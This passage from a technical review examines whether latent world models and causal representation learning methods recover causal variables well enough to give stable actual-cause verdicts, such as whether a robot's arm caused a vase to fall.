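The first condition, spectral separation, generalises the comparison of speeds on Reacher. Let R be the covariance of the predictable part of the next state, Az + Ba. Each eigenvalue of R is the predictable share of the variance in one latent direction. The smallest eigenvalue must be larger than the square of the largest, so that even the least predictable direction is easier to predict than any non-linear feature. If the most predictable direction has a share of 0.95, the least predictable one needs more than 0.9025. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments the errors changed smoothly as the difference between the smallest eigenvalue and the square of the largest passed through zero.

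The condition always fails if some latent is completely unpredictable, as the bump in the bumped-table example is. Suppose the latents are the arm's position q, with ρ = 0.99, and a bump U whose sign gives its direction. Both are standard Gaussians, and U is drawn afresh in every frame. The true latents then have correlations of 0.99 and 0 between frames. Consider an encoder with these two coordinates instead:

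h₁ = an increasing function of |q|, chosen to make h₁ a standard Gaussian
h₂ = sign(q) · |U|

The scrambled encoder's two coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, so they satisfy LeJEPA's constraint exactly. The second coordinate, h₂, takes its size from the bump and its sign from the arm, so the direction of the bump is lost. Because the arm usually stays on the same side from one frame to the next, h₂ has a correlation of 0.58 between frames. The first coordinate loses less correlation than h₂ gains, so the scrambled encoder has a lower loss than the true latents, even with an ideal predictor. If a bump lasted for several frames, it would be partly predictable, which would reduce the incentive to scramble it.

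Zhang and colleagues' second condition is that actions vary even when the state is fixed. Suppose the vase follows z′ = 0.5z + a + noise, and the policy always chooses a = −0.3z. The data then show only that z′ = 0.2z + noise. The predictors 0.5z + a, 0.2z and 0.8z + 2a all fit the data equally well, but in the second the robot's action has no effect.

Random exploration solves this problem in principle, but small amounts help only a little. Zhang and colleagues showed that if the exploration noise has standard deviation σ, a predictor with excess error δ on the policy's own actions can have an error of δ/σ² on a broader range of actions. With σ = 0.1, that is 100δ. Other predictors with the same δ may do better or worse. In simulations with four non-linear observation functions, models trained without exploration predicted well on the policy's actions but badly on others. More exploration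 improved counterfactual predictions and planning.

The proof assumes linear Gaussian dynamics, an invertible mapping from latent variables to camera images, and unlimited data. It also assumes that the latent variables are uncorrelated at any one time, which is unlikely when an arm pushes a vase. Correlated Gaussian latent variables can be rewritten as uncorrelated mixtures that still follow linear dynamics. If those mixtures meet the proof's conditions, the encoding is a rotation of the mixtures. It is therefore an invertible linear mixture of the original latent variables rather than a rotation of them.

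### Separating latents by what actions change

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, aim for component-wise recovery. Their latents need not be Gaussian or follow linear dynamics, but each must depend only on the previous state, the action and its own independent noise. The camera must be smooth and invertible. The learner minimises

−E[log p(h_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] − λH(h_t)

where h_t is the encoding at time t, p is the learned predictor and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the encodings are. The predictor must treat the coordinates of the next encoding as independent given the previous encoding and the action.

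The proof resembles the one for time series, with different actions replacing different pasts. For d latents, it requires 2d + 1 actions whose effects on the first and second derivatives of the log transition densities are linearly independent. Comparing the actions then gives enough equations to rule out any learned coordinate that mixes latents.

This condition is hard to satisfy. With Gaussian noise, the first and second derivatives are −(s_i − f_i)/σ_i² and −1/σ_i², where s_i is the latent, f_i its predicted mean and σ_i² its noise variance. If actions change only the means, the second derivatives never vary and the condition fails, so pushes that move the vase and the cup without changing their noise variance are not enough. If actions change only the variances, the two derivatives vary in a fixed proportion and the condition also fails.

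The proof also assumes that training reaches the theoretical lower bound of the loss. For λ > 1, the range in the theorem, this forces the encodings to be uniform on a cube, so their coordinates are independent. If each coordinate is a function of one true latent, the true latents must also be independent at any one time. The positions of an arm and a vase it has been pushing would usually violate this. Setting λ = 1 removes the independence requirement, and the rest of the proof appears to hold.

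The practical version, A-JEPA, replaces entropy with a contrastive term, which penalises a predictor that also gives high probability to encodings from other transitions. A-JEPA weights prediction by α and the contrastive term by 1 − α. If the contrastive term measured entropy exactly, λ would equal (1 − α)/α, and the theorem would cover α < 0.5. In simulations, recovery was poor in that range and peaked near α = 0.51. The good results therefore support the method but do not directly confirm the theorem.

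Liu and colleagues scored recovery by matching each learned coordinate to a true latent and averaging the correlations. With five latents, for which the theorem requires 11 actions, the score rose from 0.86 with five action settings to 0.96 with fifty. It fell to 0.53 as they removed observed coordinates and made the observation function less invertible. The causal graph was harder to recover, and the best F1 score was about 0.70, where 1 means every arrow is correct.

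A-JEPA also scored higher than LeWorldModel-style and other JEPA baselines in four simulated control environments with images. In one of them, a baseline retained almost all the information about the state (R² of 0.989 for a non-linear readout), but its matching score was only 0.485. In a separate test, A-JEPA trained on three types of robot predicted its own encodings well for two other types, with an R² above 0.90 after 20 steps. This shows that the learned dynamics transfer, but the test does not measure whether the coordinates correspond to causal variables.

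### Separating latents by what they change in the image

The rotation can also be removed after training, without using actions. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (*DSReg*, 2026) start from an encoding that is a rotation of independent Gaussian latents and look for the rotation in which each coordinate affects as few observed variables as possible.

In the earlier example of the vase and cup on the tray, pushes alone could not separate the positions q₁ and q₂ from the rotated pair s and d. If the observation consists of three numbers, two depending on the vase and one on the cup, the matrix of derivatives ∂x/∂q has three non-zero entries. Changing s or d moves both objects, so the matrix of derivatives with respect to s and d has six. Minimising the number of non-zero entries therefore selects the true positions.

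Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers each latent up to order and sign under two further conditions. First, no two latents may affect exactly the same set of observed variables. One set may contain another, so lighting that affects every pixel is allowed. Second, each observed variable that depends on several latents must respond to them in sufficiently different, non-linear ways, so that no rotation of the latents removes a dependence. The‌ variable x = q₁ + q₂ violates this condition because it depends on both q₁ and q₂ but not on the rotated latent d.

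For camera images, the first condition is stricter than it looks, because the theorem counts a pixel as affected if the latent can change it anywhere in the latent's range. If the vase and the cup can each reach every part of the tray, they can affect the same pixels, and the theorem does not apply. The method the researchers run may still separate the two objects, because it estimates the derivatives near many individual scenes and minimises the sum of their absolute values, and in most scenes the vase and the cup occupy different pixels. But this criterion differs from the theorem's, and the two criteria can select different rotations.

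In simulations, the method recovered the latents almost perfectly when the sets of affected variables differed. It failed when the sets coincided, although it still isolated the pair of latents that shared a set. On encoders trained from pixels, it matched a rotation fitted with the true labels. It also improved results on six downstream tests, including image editing and control through a few latents. All of these tests used simulated or rendered data.

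DSReg searches only over rotations of the encoding it starts from, so it cannot repair a non-linear distortion or separate latents that were correlated to begin with. The Reacher results suggest that this encoding may be poor when a robot follows a trained policy.

### Masking whole objects

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) takes a more practical approach and makes no claim of identifiability. A pretrained, frozen encoder divides each video frame into "slots", which ideally contain one object each. During training, the system hides the recent history of some objects, except for their earliest state, and the predictor must reconstruct the hidden history from the other objects and the actions. This is meant to stop the predictor from simply extending each object's own path.

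Their theorem assumes that the slots already correspond to objects. It shows that the best predictor of a hidden object uses the smallest set of other variables that carries all the available information about it. Nam and colleagues state that these variables need not be causes. On the tray, for example, the cup's movement predicts the hidden vase's movement well because the same push moves both, even though moving the cup by hand would leave the vase where it is. The predictor also receives later frames within the history window, so it can infer a cause from its effects.

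On CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, masking four of the seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different encoder, masking two slots raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but masking four lowered it to 34.1%. A separate module, trained on the predicted trajectories, answered the questions, so the scores do not show directly that the world model computes correct counterfactuals.

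On a block-pushing task, masking raised planning success from 76.0% to 88.7%. A model that used image patches reached 91.3%, but needed about a hundred times as many input features and took more than eight times as long to plan. Slots make it easier to refer to "the vase" or "the cup", but each slot in this experiment is a vector of 128 numbers, and nothing in the training separates the vase's position from its speed or the force acting on it.

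## Testing recovered variables in real systems and trained networks

The theorems apply to models that fit the data perfectly, which no trained network does. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers need a system whose true variables they know, usually because they built or simulated it. They can then score how well the learned variables match the true ones.

### Two recovery scores

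The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests for component-wise recovery. Researchers correlate every learned coordinate with every true variable, pair them to make the total absolute correlation as large as possible, and average the absolute correlations of the pairs. The R² of a linear readout, the share of variance it explains, tests for linear recovery.

Suppose the arm's movement a and the bump U are independent with variance 1, and an encoder stores the rotated pair

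h₁ = (a + U)/√2
h₂ = (a − U)/√2

A linear readout recovers the arm's movement exactly as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and the bump as (h₁ − h₂)/√2, so R² is 1. But each coordinate's absolute correlation with either variable is only 1/√2, so the MCC is about 0.71. A rotation that mixes 16 variables in equal parts would lower the MCC to 0.25 and leave R² at 1.

| True variables | Encoder stores | R² | MCC | Component-wise recovery |
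|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and U, independent Gaussians | a and U | 1 | 1 | yes |
| a and U, independent Gaussians | (a + U)/√2 and (a − U)/√2 | 1 | 0.71 | no |
| a and U, independent Gaussians | a³ and U³ | 0.60 | 0.77 | yes |
| U and D, equal variance, correlation 0.9 | U and U + D | 1 | 0.99 | no |

The MCC can be too low or too high. Cubing the variables is harmless, because each coordinate still tracks one variable, but it lowers both scores. Rank correlations avoid this problem. In the last row, D is the vase's displacement, and the learned version of it contains as much of the bump as of the displacement. The MCC is still 0.99 because the bump and the displacement are so strongly correlated. Soft interventions leave this kind of mixing, and a high MCC is weak evidence that it is absent.

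Both scores also average over many scenes, so they can miss an error in the single scene that a judgement of actual cause concerns. For example, if the rotation acts only on a ring near r = 1.4 that contains 1% of scenes, and turns them by up to 90 degrees, the MCC remains at about 0.99 or higher. Yet in some of those scenes, the coordinate for the arm holds the value of the bump.

### A physical test with known variables

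Most causal representation learning papers test their methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge instead used a physical apparatus, a long chamber with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers in between. The five true variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers set all five, so they know their true values for every photograph.

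The polarisers dim the light by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames show each angle separately. A standard supervised network recovered all five variables from new images, so the photographs contain the necessary information.

The researchers generated the values of the five variables by computer, following the causal structure each method assumes, so the test concerns only the mixing function. For comparison, they also ran each method on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

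They tried one method from each of three families:

- Contrastive CRL, by Buchholz and others, uses separate datasets with an intervention on one variable in each. It received 60,000 images. On simulated images its MCC was 0.89, and on real ones 0.29. The graph it learned from real images also changed with each random starting point.
- A multiview method looks for the variables that two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the three colours from the images and a set of light sensors. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the images and the angle sensors, even though those sensors report the angles almost directly.
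- CITRIS, which uses a record of which variable was the target at each time step, had an average R² of 0.09 between each true variable and the latents assigned to it. Scores for wrong pairings reached 0.62. The results on simulated images were almost the same.

Noise probably explains the failure of contrastive CRL. The method assumes that the same variables always produce the same image, but the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add errors. Gamella and colleagues could not explain the other two failures this way, because those methods also did badly without noise. The networks may have had unsuitable architectures, or the optimisation may have settled on a poor solution. The researchers tried a wide range of settings and consulted the developers of the first two methods. For CITRIS they left out a model-selection step from the original experiments, because it requires the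 true values of the variables, which a robot would not have.

Three methods are a small sample, and later ones may do better. Success in the tunnel would have been weaker evidence than failure, since the tunnel is much simpler than a room with a robot. Still, these failures occurred on data that satisfied each method's assumptions about the latent variables, so a proof of identifiability is a poor guide to whether an available implementation will work.

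### What latent world models encode about physics

A different weakness of world models like LeWorldModel is that some variables may never enter the encoding. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulated environment called POKEWORLD to measure this. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change from episode to episode but cannot be seen in any single frame. Drag determines how fast a gliding object slows down, mass determines how much a push changes its velocity, and stiffness determines the height and duration of the force peak on contact.

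The researchers trained small world models with about five million parameters. The models differed in which sensors they received and which they had to predict. The researchers then fitted a linear readout for each property. The table gives each readout's R² on stretches of video with contact.

| Inputs | Targets besides future encodings | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| camera | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
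| camera, finger motion, touch | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| camera | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| camera, finger motion, touch | finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Giving the model a touch sensor did not help it recover stiffness, but training it to predict touch did. A supervised network that saw all the sensors reached 0.78 for stiffness and 0.41 for drag, so the world models made only part of the available information easy to read.

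Tan and colleagues explain this through the squared-error loss, which is minimised by predicting the average outcome given what the model has encoded. Encoding a property therefore reduces the loss only if the property changes that average. Stiffness hardly affects where the object goes, but it strongly affects the force peak. By the same reasoning, training on the bumped table rewards an encoding that separates bumps above 0.8 from weaker ones, but gives little reward for encoding a bump's exact strength unless another target depends on it.

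Recovery also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. When a strongly regularised model predicted only the next frame, a linear readout of the object's position had an R² of 0.05. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised it to 0.90. With weaker regularisation the gain was smaller, from 0.85 to 0.99.

Tan and colleagues found the same dependence on training targets in recordings of real robots. Before training, a linear readout of the current contact force from the network's encodings had an R² of 0.91. Training the network to predict only future encodings lowered R² below zero, even though force was one of its inputs. When the network was also trained to predict force and the robot's pose, R² was 0.88.

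A model's forecasts can use a variable incorrectly even when the variable has a good readout. To check for this, the researchers divided the effect of a property on the forecast by its effect in the simulator. A ratio of 1 is correct, and 0 means the property has no effect on the forecast. For gliding objects, the forecasts of the model in the last row had a ratio of 1.04 for drag, although a linear readout captured drag only partially. Another model, trained with extra targets computed from the simulator's hidden state, had an almost perfect drag readout on glides, yet it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

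The results for mass are the most relevant to judgements about actions. The extra targets raised the readout of mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but the error in the predicted effect of a push, compared with no push, rose from 0.68 to 0.72, where 1 is the error of a model that predicts no effect. Even a model that received the true mass had an error of 0.65. Training a new prediction head directly on the difference between the two outcomes did help, cutting the error from 0.34 to 0.19 in a separate comparison. Deciding whether the robot's arm made the vase fall requires the same kind of prediction, which a linear readout does not test.

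### Looking for state variables in V-JEPA 2

Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a much larger model, on more than a million hours of internet video with no causal objective. Researchers can still look for something like a causal variable in its internal activations, then intervene on those activations to see whether later computations depend on what they found.

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* applies this approach to the direction of motion, using 400 synthetic clips with eight directions and a frozen 24-layer encoder with 326 million parameters. A linear classifier identified the direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. With 1,024 dimensions and only 400 clips, a linear classifier can usually fit its training examples whatever the labels are, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy.

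The study used three families of interventions and four matched controls. Removing the layer 7 subspace associated with direction had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. The ratio was 54 in a larger version of the model and 5.3 on real video. These results are good evidence that the network uses information about direction.

This result is weaker evidence for a separate variable because the subspace occupied 57% of the latent dimensions, so it could also encode speed, position and anything else that varies with direction. The study also reports that its subspaces aligned only moderately, with a score of 0.35 out of 1, while the causal effect carried over almost completely, at 0.99. It concludes that causal structure is more stable than its geometry. But if rather different subspaces can have the same effect, we can't use the effect to determine which of them is the variable.

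Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, examined V-JEPA 2 and another video encoder and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. To measure how widely the network spreads this information, they fitted a linear readout, removed the dimension it used, and repeated until a linear readout no longer worked. Direction took about 40 to 50 rounds. Shifting the encoding along one readout dimension left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while shifting it along all of them brought the error below half a degree.

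They also compared V-JEPA 2's subspace for direction with its subspace for distinguishing physically possible videos from impossible ones. The two were nearly perpendicular, whereas a physics engine would use the same velocity variable for both tasks. However, performance on both tasks dropped when they suppressed short-range attention in the layers where direction emerges. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on the videos fell from 78% to 62%, while image classification barely changed.

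Direction appears at different depths in the two studies, possibly because choosing among eight directions is easier than estimating an angle. Both find that the information is spread over many dimensions, which Joseph and colleagues take as evidence against compact state variables. That seems right for the network's own coordinates, but a suitable transformation might still gather the information into a single variable, so the conclusion may depend on how much transformation we allow.

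### Alignment maps that fit anything

A common test of whether a network implements some algorithm uses an alignment map, an invertible function from a layer's activations to new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, then runs the network on one input while replacing those coordinates with their values from a second input. The intervention succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement, and the success rate is called interchange intervention accuracy. The theory behind such comparisons is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for research on how networks work internally.

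Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for the task passes this test on any network that meets five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, every output must be reachable from some activations in each layer, the algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in order, and the network must solve the task.

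1. The activations determine the input, so the map can compute what the algorithm's variable would be and store it in the assigned coordinate.
2. Replacing that coordinate creates a new combination of values, for which the algorithm specifies an output.
3. Some activations produce that output, so the inverse map can send the new combination there. Only countably many combinations can arise, which leaves room to give each one its own activations.

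The map does the algorithm's work, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into an output.

The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must complete the sentence with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues used a flexible neural network as the alignment map and reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a simpler network that compares pairs of inputs, certain variables had seemed harder to find in the third layer with linear maps, but the difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps.

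### What justifies a limit on the map?

Researchers usually respond by requiring the map to be linear, and often orthogonal, as a rotation is. The theorem then no longer applies, and the test can fail. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was near perfect from the start. The linear result therefore seems more informative, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

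Restricting the maps also does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They allowed only simple maps, which assign groups of neurons to logic gates, and still found 159 that passed the intervention test perfectly, spread over two algorithms. They also found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

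As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one either.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have more than one valid explanation. If an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behaviour, several can be equally good. Accepting several is reasonable for some purposes, but not for assigning responsibility, because one explanation might attribute an outcome to the robot's movement and another might not.

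We can also choose between maps by testing them on new inputs. In the language task, the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. It is therefore worth testing any map, whatever its form, on new kinds of input. But a flexible map that passes may still not describe the network, because the map itself may have learned a general rule.

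A better justification for the choice of map would come from how the network was trained. Where the conditions of the LeJEPA theorem hold, an orthogonal map is the right choice regardless of how well it scores. However, the conditions failed for Reacher under a trained policy, and the theorem does not cover V-JEPA 2 because it has a different training objective.

Even requiring an orthogonal map does not always determine the choice of variables. For the tray that carries a vase and a cup, one algorithm could track the positions of the two objects and another could track the rotated coordinates s and d. A network that predicts the tray correctly passes the intervention test perfectly for both algorithms, each with its own orthogonal map. Replacing the vase's coordinate moves only the vase, as the first algorithm requires, and replacing s moves both objects, as the second requires.

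## Which verdicts change when the latent variables are transformed

A designer who asks whether the robot's arm broke the vase needs the answer to be the same in every model consistent with the data, but she does not need to recover every latent variable. The identifiability theorems state how these models can differ, for example by a reordering or rotation of the latent variables, so we can check which verdicts stay the same under each transformation. Halpern and Hitchcock asked a related question about when verdicts stay the same as a modeller adds variables, and noted that nobody had yet worked out the conditions. The derivations below apply Halpern's definition directly and do not come from a published theorem.

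### Determinate verdicts

Let 𝓜 be the set of models that fit the data perfectly and satisfy the stated assumptions. Each model M in this set describes a recorded case, such as the vase's fall, with its own variables and its own context u_M. The verdict on whether X = x caused φ is determinate if one of two things holds:

- X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u_M) for every M in 𝓜, or
- X = x is not an actual cause of φ in (M, u_M) for any M in 𝓜.

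To compare models, we have to translate events about latent variables into each model's variables. Events about anchored variables, such as a recorded command or a labelled outcome, need no translation because these variables mean the same in every model. If some model in 𝓜 has no variables whose values express the event, we count the verdict as not determinate.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest representing uncertainty about the model with probabilities, which gives a probability that one event caused another. A determinate verdict has probability 0 or 1 however we weight the models in 𝓜. The probability of any other verdict depends on the weights, and more data of the same kind will not change the weights, because all the models fit equally well.

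### Reordering and rescaling preserve every verdict

Component-wise recovery leaves the order of the variables unknown, along with an invertible function of each. Reordering only changes names, so we can ignore it. Suppose one model has variables S_1, …, S_n with equations S_i := f_i(other variables, E), and a second model stores S′_i = h_i(S_i) instead, where each h_i is invertible. Its equations are the old ones in new units:

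S′_i := h_i( f_i( h_j⁻¹(S′_j) for all j ≠ i, E ) )

1. In any context, solving both sets of equations in causal order gives S′_i = h_i(S_i) for every variable. The first variables depend only on E, and each later one depends only on E and variables that already match.
2. Setting S_i to s in the first model corresponds to setting S′_i to h_i(s) in the second. Each change replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others matching, so step 1 also applies to the altered models. Every intervention in either model therefore has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the counterpart acts on the same variables.
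3. The actual value of S′_j is h_j applied to the actual value of S_j. Holding a set W at its actual values in one model is therefore the same as holding it at its actual values in the other.
4. AC1 holds in both models or in neither, because the same events happened. For AC2, Halpern calls the contingency and the alternative value together a witness. If W and x′ are a witness in the first model, W and h(x′) are a witness in the second. AC3 also carries over, since the parts of the candidate cause correspond one to one.

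Each h_i has an inverse, so the same argument applies from the second model to the first and shows that the second model has no extra causes. The transformation therefore changes none of the verdicts.

This works only if we translate the events too. If a model stores U³ in place of the bump's strength U, the threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.512. A bump of 0.9 topples the vase, but the model stores it as 0.729, so a designer who compared that number with 0.8 would conclude that the vase should have stayed up.

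The proof uses only the equations, interventions and actual values in Halpern's definition, so it also covers his two earlier versions. Halpern and Hitchcock treat this invariance under relabelling as a problem. In one of their examples, a forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. In another, a victim survives if an assassin withholds poison from the victim's coffee or a bodyguard adds an antidote to it. Relabelling the variables turns one model into the other, so a definition based only on equations has to treat the bodyguard's action like the lightning. Most people do not want to treat them alike when the coffee contained no poison. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of how normal each state of the world is. Relabelling then preserves verdicts only if the new model inherits the ranking along with the equations.

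The variables S_i can also be vectors. If a learner separates the vase from the arm but mixes position and speed within each, we can treat each object as a single variable and repeat the four steps. The verdicts don't change as long as causes and contingencies involve whole objects.

The remaining assumption is that the second model's equations are the first model's equations expressed in new units. This may not hold, because data that determine the variables do not always determine the equations.

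### A rotation turns a bystander into a cause

Now let the learner recover the latent variables only up to a rotation, which is the best the LeJEPA theorem offers. In the bumped-table example, the recorded command a stays in the model as an anchored variable. The latent variables are the bump U and the arm's movement, which equals a. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

Z₁ := (E_U + a)/√2
Z₂ := (a − E_U)/√2
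V := 1 if (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0

The rotated model represents the bump's strength as (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2. In the actual case, E_U = a = 1, so Z₁ = 1.41 and Z₂ = 0.

| Change | Held at its actual value | Z₁ | Z₂ | (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the actual case) | – | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | falls |
| a = 0 | nothing | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | falls |
| a = 0 | Z₁ = 1.41 | 1.41 | −0.71 | 1.5 | falls |
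| a = 0 | Z₂ = 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | stays up |

The second row shows that the rotated model correctly predicts what happens if the robot keeps still, and it is also correct for any other command. But the last row is a witness for AC2, so the robot's movement is now an actual cause of the fall, and under the causal penalty rule the robot would receive a penalty of c instead of none.

Z₂ measures the difference between the arm's movement and the bump, which were equal in the actual case. Holding Z₂ at 0 while stopping the arm forces the model to keep them equal by shrinking the bump to 0.5. The definition does not require that anyone could physically hold such a quantity fixed.

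Holding Z₂ at 0 also keeps the vase up if we drop the shared input and draw an arrow between the latents. The bump is 0.5 if we use Z₂ := √2·a − Z₁, and 0 if we use Z₁ := √2·a − Z₂. The rest of this example uses the version without an arrow because it matches world models such as LeWorldModel, which predict all coordinates of the next state together.

In the rotated model, the arm affects the vase along two paths whose effects cancel exactly. A faithfulness assumption would rule out this cancellation, but joint-embedding training does not impose one.

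**How much rotation it takes.** For a general angle t, let Z₁ = U cos t + a sin t and Z₂ = a cos t − U sin t, so that the model represents the bump as Z₁ cos t − Z₂ sin t. Setting a to 0 and holding one coordinate fixed gives

1 − ½ sin 2t if we hold Z₂
1 + ½ sin 2t if we hold Z₁

The verdict flips when the smaller of these is below 0.8, which means |sin 2t| > 0.4. Between 0 and 90 degrees, this happens from about 11.8 to 78.2 degrees, or 74% of the range, and the pattern repeats every quarter turn. A reflection is a rotation followed by a sign change in one coordinate, so reflections add no new cases. At exactly 90 degrees, the rotation only swaps the two variables and reverses a sign, so the original verdict holds, as the proof above requires. If we considered all angles equally likely, we could say that the robot caused the fall with probability 0.74, but this number would describe only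 our prior over angles, not the vase.

The robot is easier to blame when the alternative command differs more from the actual one. If they differ by d, the verdict flips when |sin 2t| > 0.4/d. For d = 2, this holds for 87% of angles t.

With the alternative fixed at a = 0, a rotation changes the represented bump by at most ½. If the actual bump has strength 1.3 or more, the represented bump stays at 0.8 or above, so the robot is not a cause at any angle, and the verdict is determinate even though the latent variables are not identified. A rotation by angle t flips the verdict whenever the bump's strength is at least 0.8 but less than 0.8 + ½|sin 2t|. If bump strengths follow a standard Gaussian, then among falls that happened while a was 1, a 45-degree rotation flips about 54% of the verdicts and a 5-degree rotation flips about 11%.

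General linear recovery has no such safe zone. If Z₂ := a is still the arm's movement and Z₁ := E_U + k·a for some number k, the vase falls when Z₁ − k·Z₂ ≥ 0.8. Setting a to 0 while holding Z₂ at 1 gives a represented bump of U − k. If k is large enough, this is below 0.8 and the robot counts as a cause of the fall, however hard the person hit the table.

In the true model, the bump (U = 1) is a cause of the fall. The 45-degree model can express the bump only as a relation, Z₁ − Z₂ = √2, and Halpern's definition accepts only variables taking particular values as causes. Changing either Z₁ or Z₂ enough keeps the vase up, so each coordinate is a but-for cause of the fall, but neither represents the bump on its own.

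### The same effect in a published example

Halpern gives an example where a similar change of variables changes the verdict, although he specifies the variables by hand. An engineer flips a switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives anyway. If a single variable represents which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. The flip becomes a cause if we replace that variable with two, one for "the train went left" and one for "the train went right". When we hold "went left" at its actual value of 0 and leave the switch unflipped, the train is on neither track and never arrives.

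Halpern and Hitchcock object that the two track variables are arguably not independent, since a train cannot be on both tracks at once. They prefer variables for whether each track is blocked, which restore the original verdict under the modified definition. Halpern's own reply is that a train failing to go left when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened, so we may disregard that contingency.

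A designer could give the same reply for the rotated model and discard every combination of values that never occurs in the data. This would remove the unwanted witness, in which the arm has moved halfway despite a command to stay still. But it would also remove the witness for Suzy's throw, in which Billy throws with perfect aim and his stone fails to hit the bottle. A filter based only on observed data cannot remove the first witness and keep the second.

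### Mixing with a parent hides a real cause

The rotation changed the graph by adding paths from the arm to the vase. In the next example, every arrow stays in place, but one cause no longer counts as a cause.

A robot pushes a vase towards the edge of a table with force Z₁ = 1, where the alternative is 0. A second machine also pushes it, with force Z₂, and eases off by 0.9 for every unit of force the robot supplies. The machine's setting is N = 1, and the vase falls if the total force is at least 0.5:

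Z₁ := E₁
Z₂ := N − 0.9·Z₁
Y := 1 if Z₁ + Z₂ ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

This is a continuous version of the Suzy and Billy example. The robot supplies 1 out of a total force of 1.1, and the machine would have taken over if the robot had not pushed.

The robot's push is a parent of the machine's push and also affects the fall directly, so it is a surrounding parent of Z₂. When the interventions are soft, a learner may therefore store Z₂′ = Z₂ + 0.8·Z₁ in place of Z₂. The rewritten model is

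Z₂′ := N − 0.1·Z₁
Y := 1 if 0.2·Z₁ + Z₂′ ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

| Second variable | Change | Held at its actual value | Second variable's value | Total force | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₂ | none | – | 0.1 | 1.1 | falls |
| Z₂ | Z₁ = 0 | nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | falls |
| Z₂ | Z₁ = 0 | Z₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | stays up |
| Z₂′ | none | – | 0.9 | 1.1 | falls |
| Z₂′ | Z₁ = 0 | nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | falls |
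| Z₂′ | Z₁ = 0 | Z₂′ | 0.9 | 0.9 | falls |

The robot's push is an actual cause in the model with Z₂ but not in the model with Z₂′, where most of the robot's contribution counts as part of Z₂′ and so stays in place when we hold Z₂′ fixed. Both models have the same three arrows, and neither contains influences that cancel exactly, since the robot's push raises the total force by 0.1 per unit in each.

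More generally, let Z₂′ = Z₂ + c·Z₁. Holding Z₂′ at its actual value and setting Z₁ to 0 leaves a total force of 0.1 + c, so the robot is a cause exactly when c is below 0.4. Every value of c is allowed except 0.9 and 1, which remove an arrow, so the data permit infinitely many models on each side of 0.4. If the machine's true force were instead Z₂′ with c at least 0.4, a learner that stored Z₂ would wrongly count the robot as a cause.

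Jin and Syrgkanis proved that every model that meets their conditions has a rival with the same graph in which every variable depends on all of its surrounding parents. This remains true if we also assume faithfulness. For general non-linear models, the theorem does not establish how strong the dependence is, and a weak dependence might leave a given verdict unchanged.

The mixing also appeared in simulations. On linear models with 5, 8 and 10 latent variables, the algorithm recovered the exact graph about 80% of the time, and its median error was below 1% when mixing with surrounding parents counted as correct. In one model, the error was also measured as distance to the true variables. It was still small for variables without surrounding parents but much larger for the others. An algorithm can therefore succeed by the standard of its theorem and still return a mixed variable like Z₂′.

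### But-for verdicts between anchored variables

In both examples, changing the action without holding any variable fixed gave the same outcome before and after the transformation. This is true whenever the action and the outcome are anchored.

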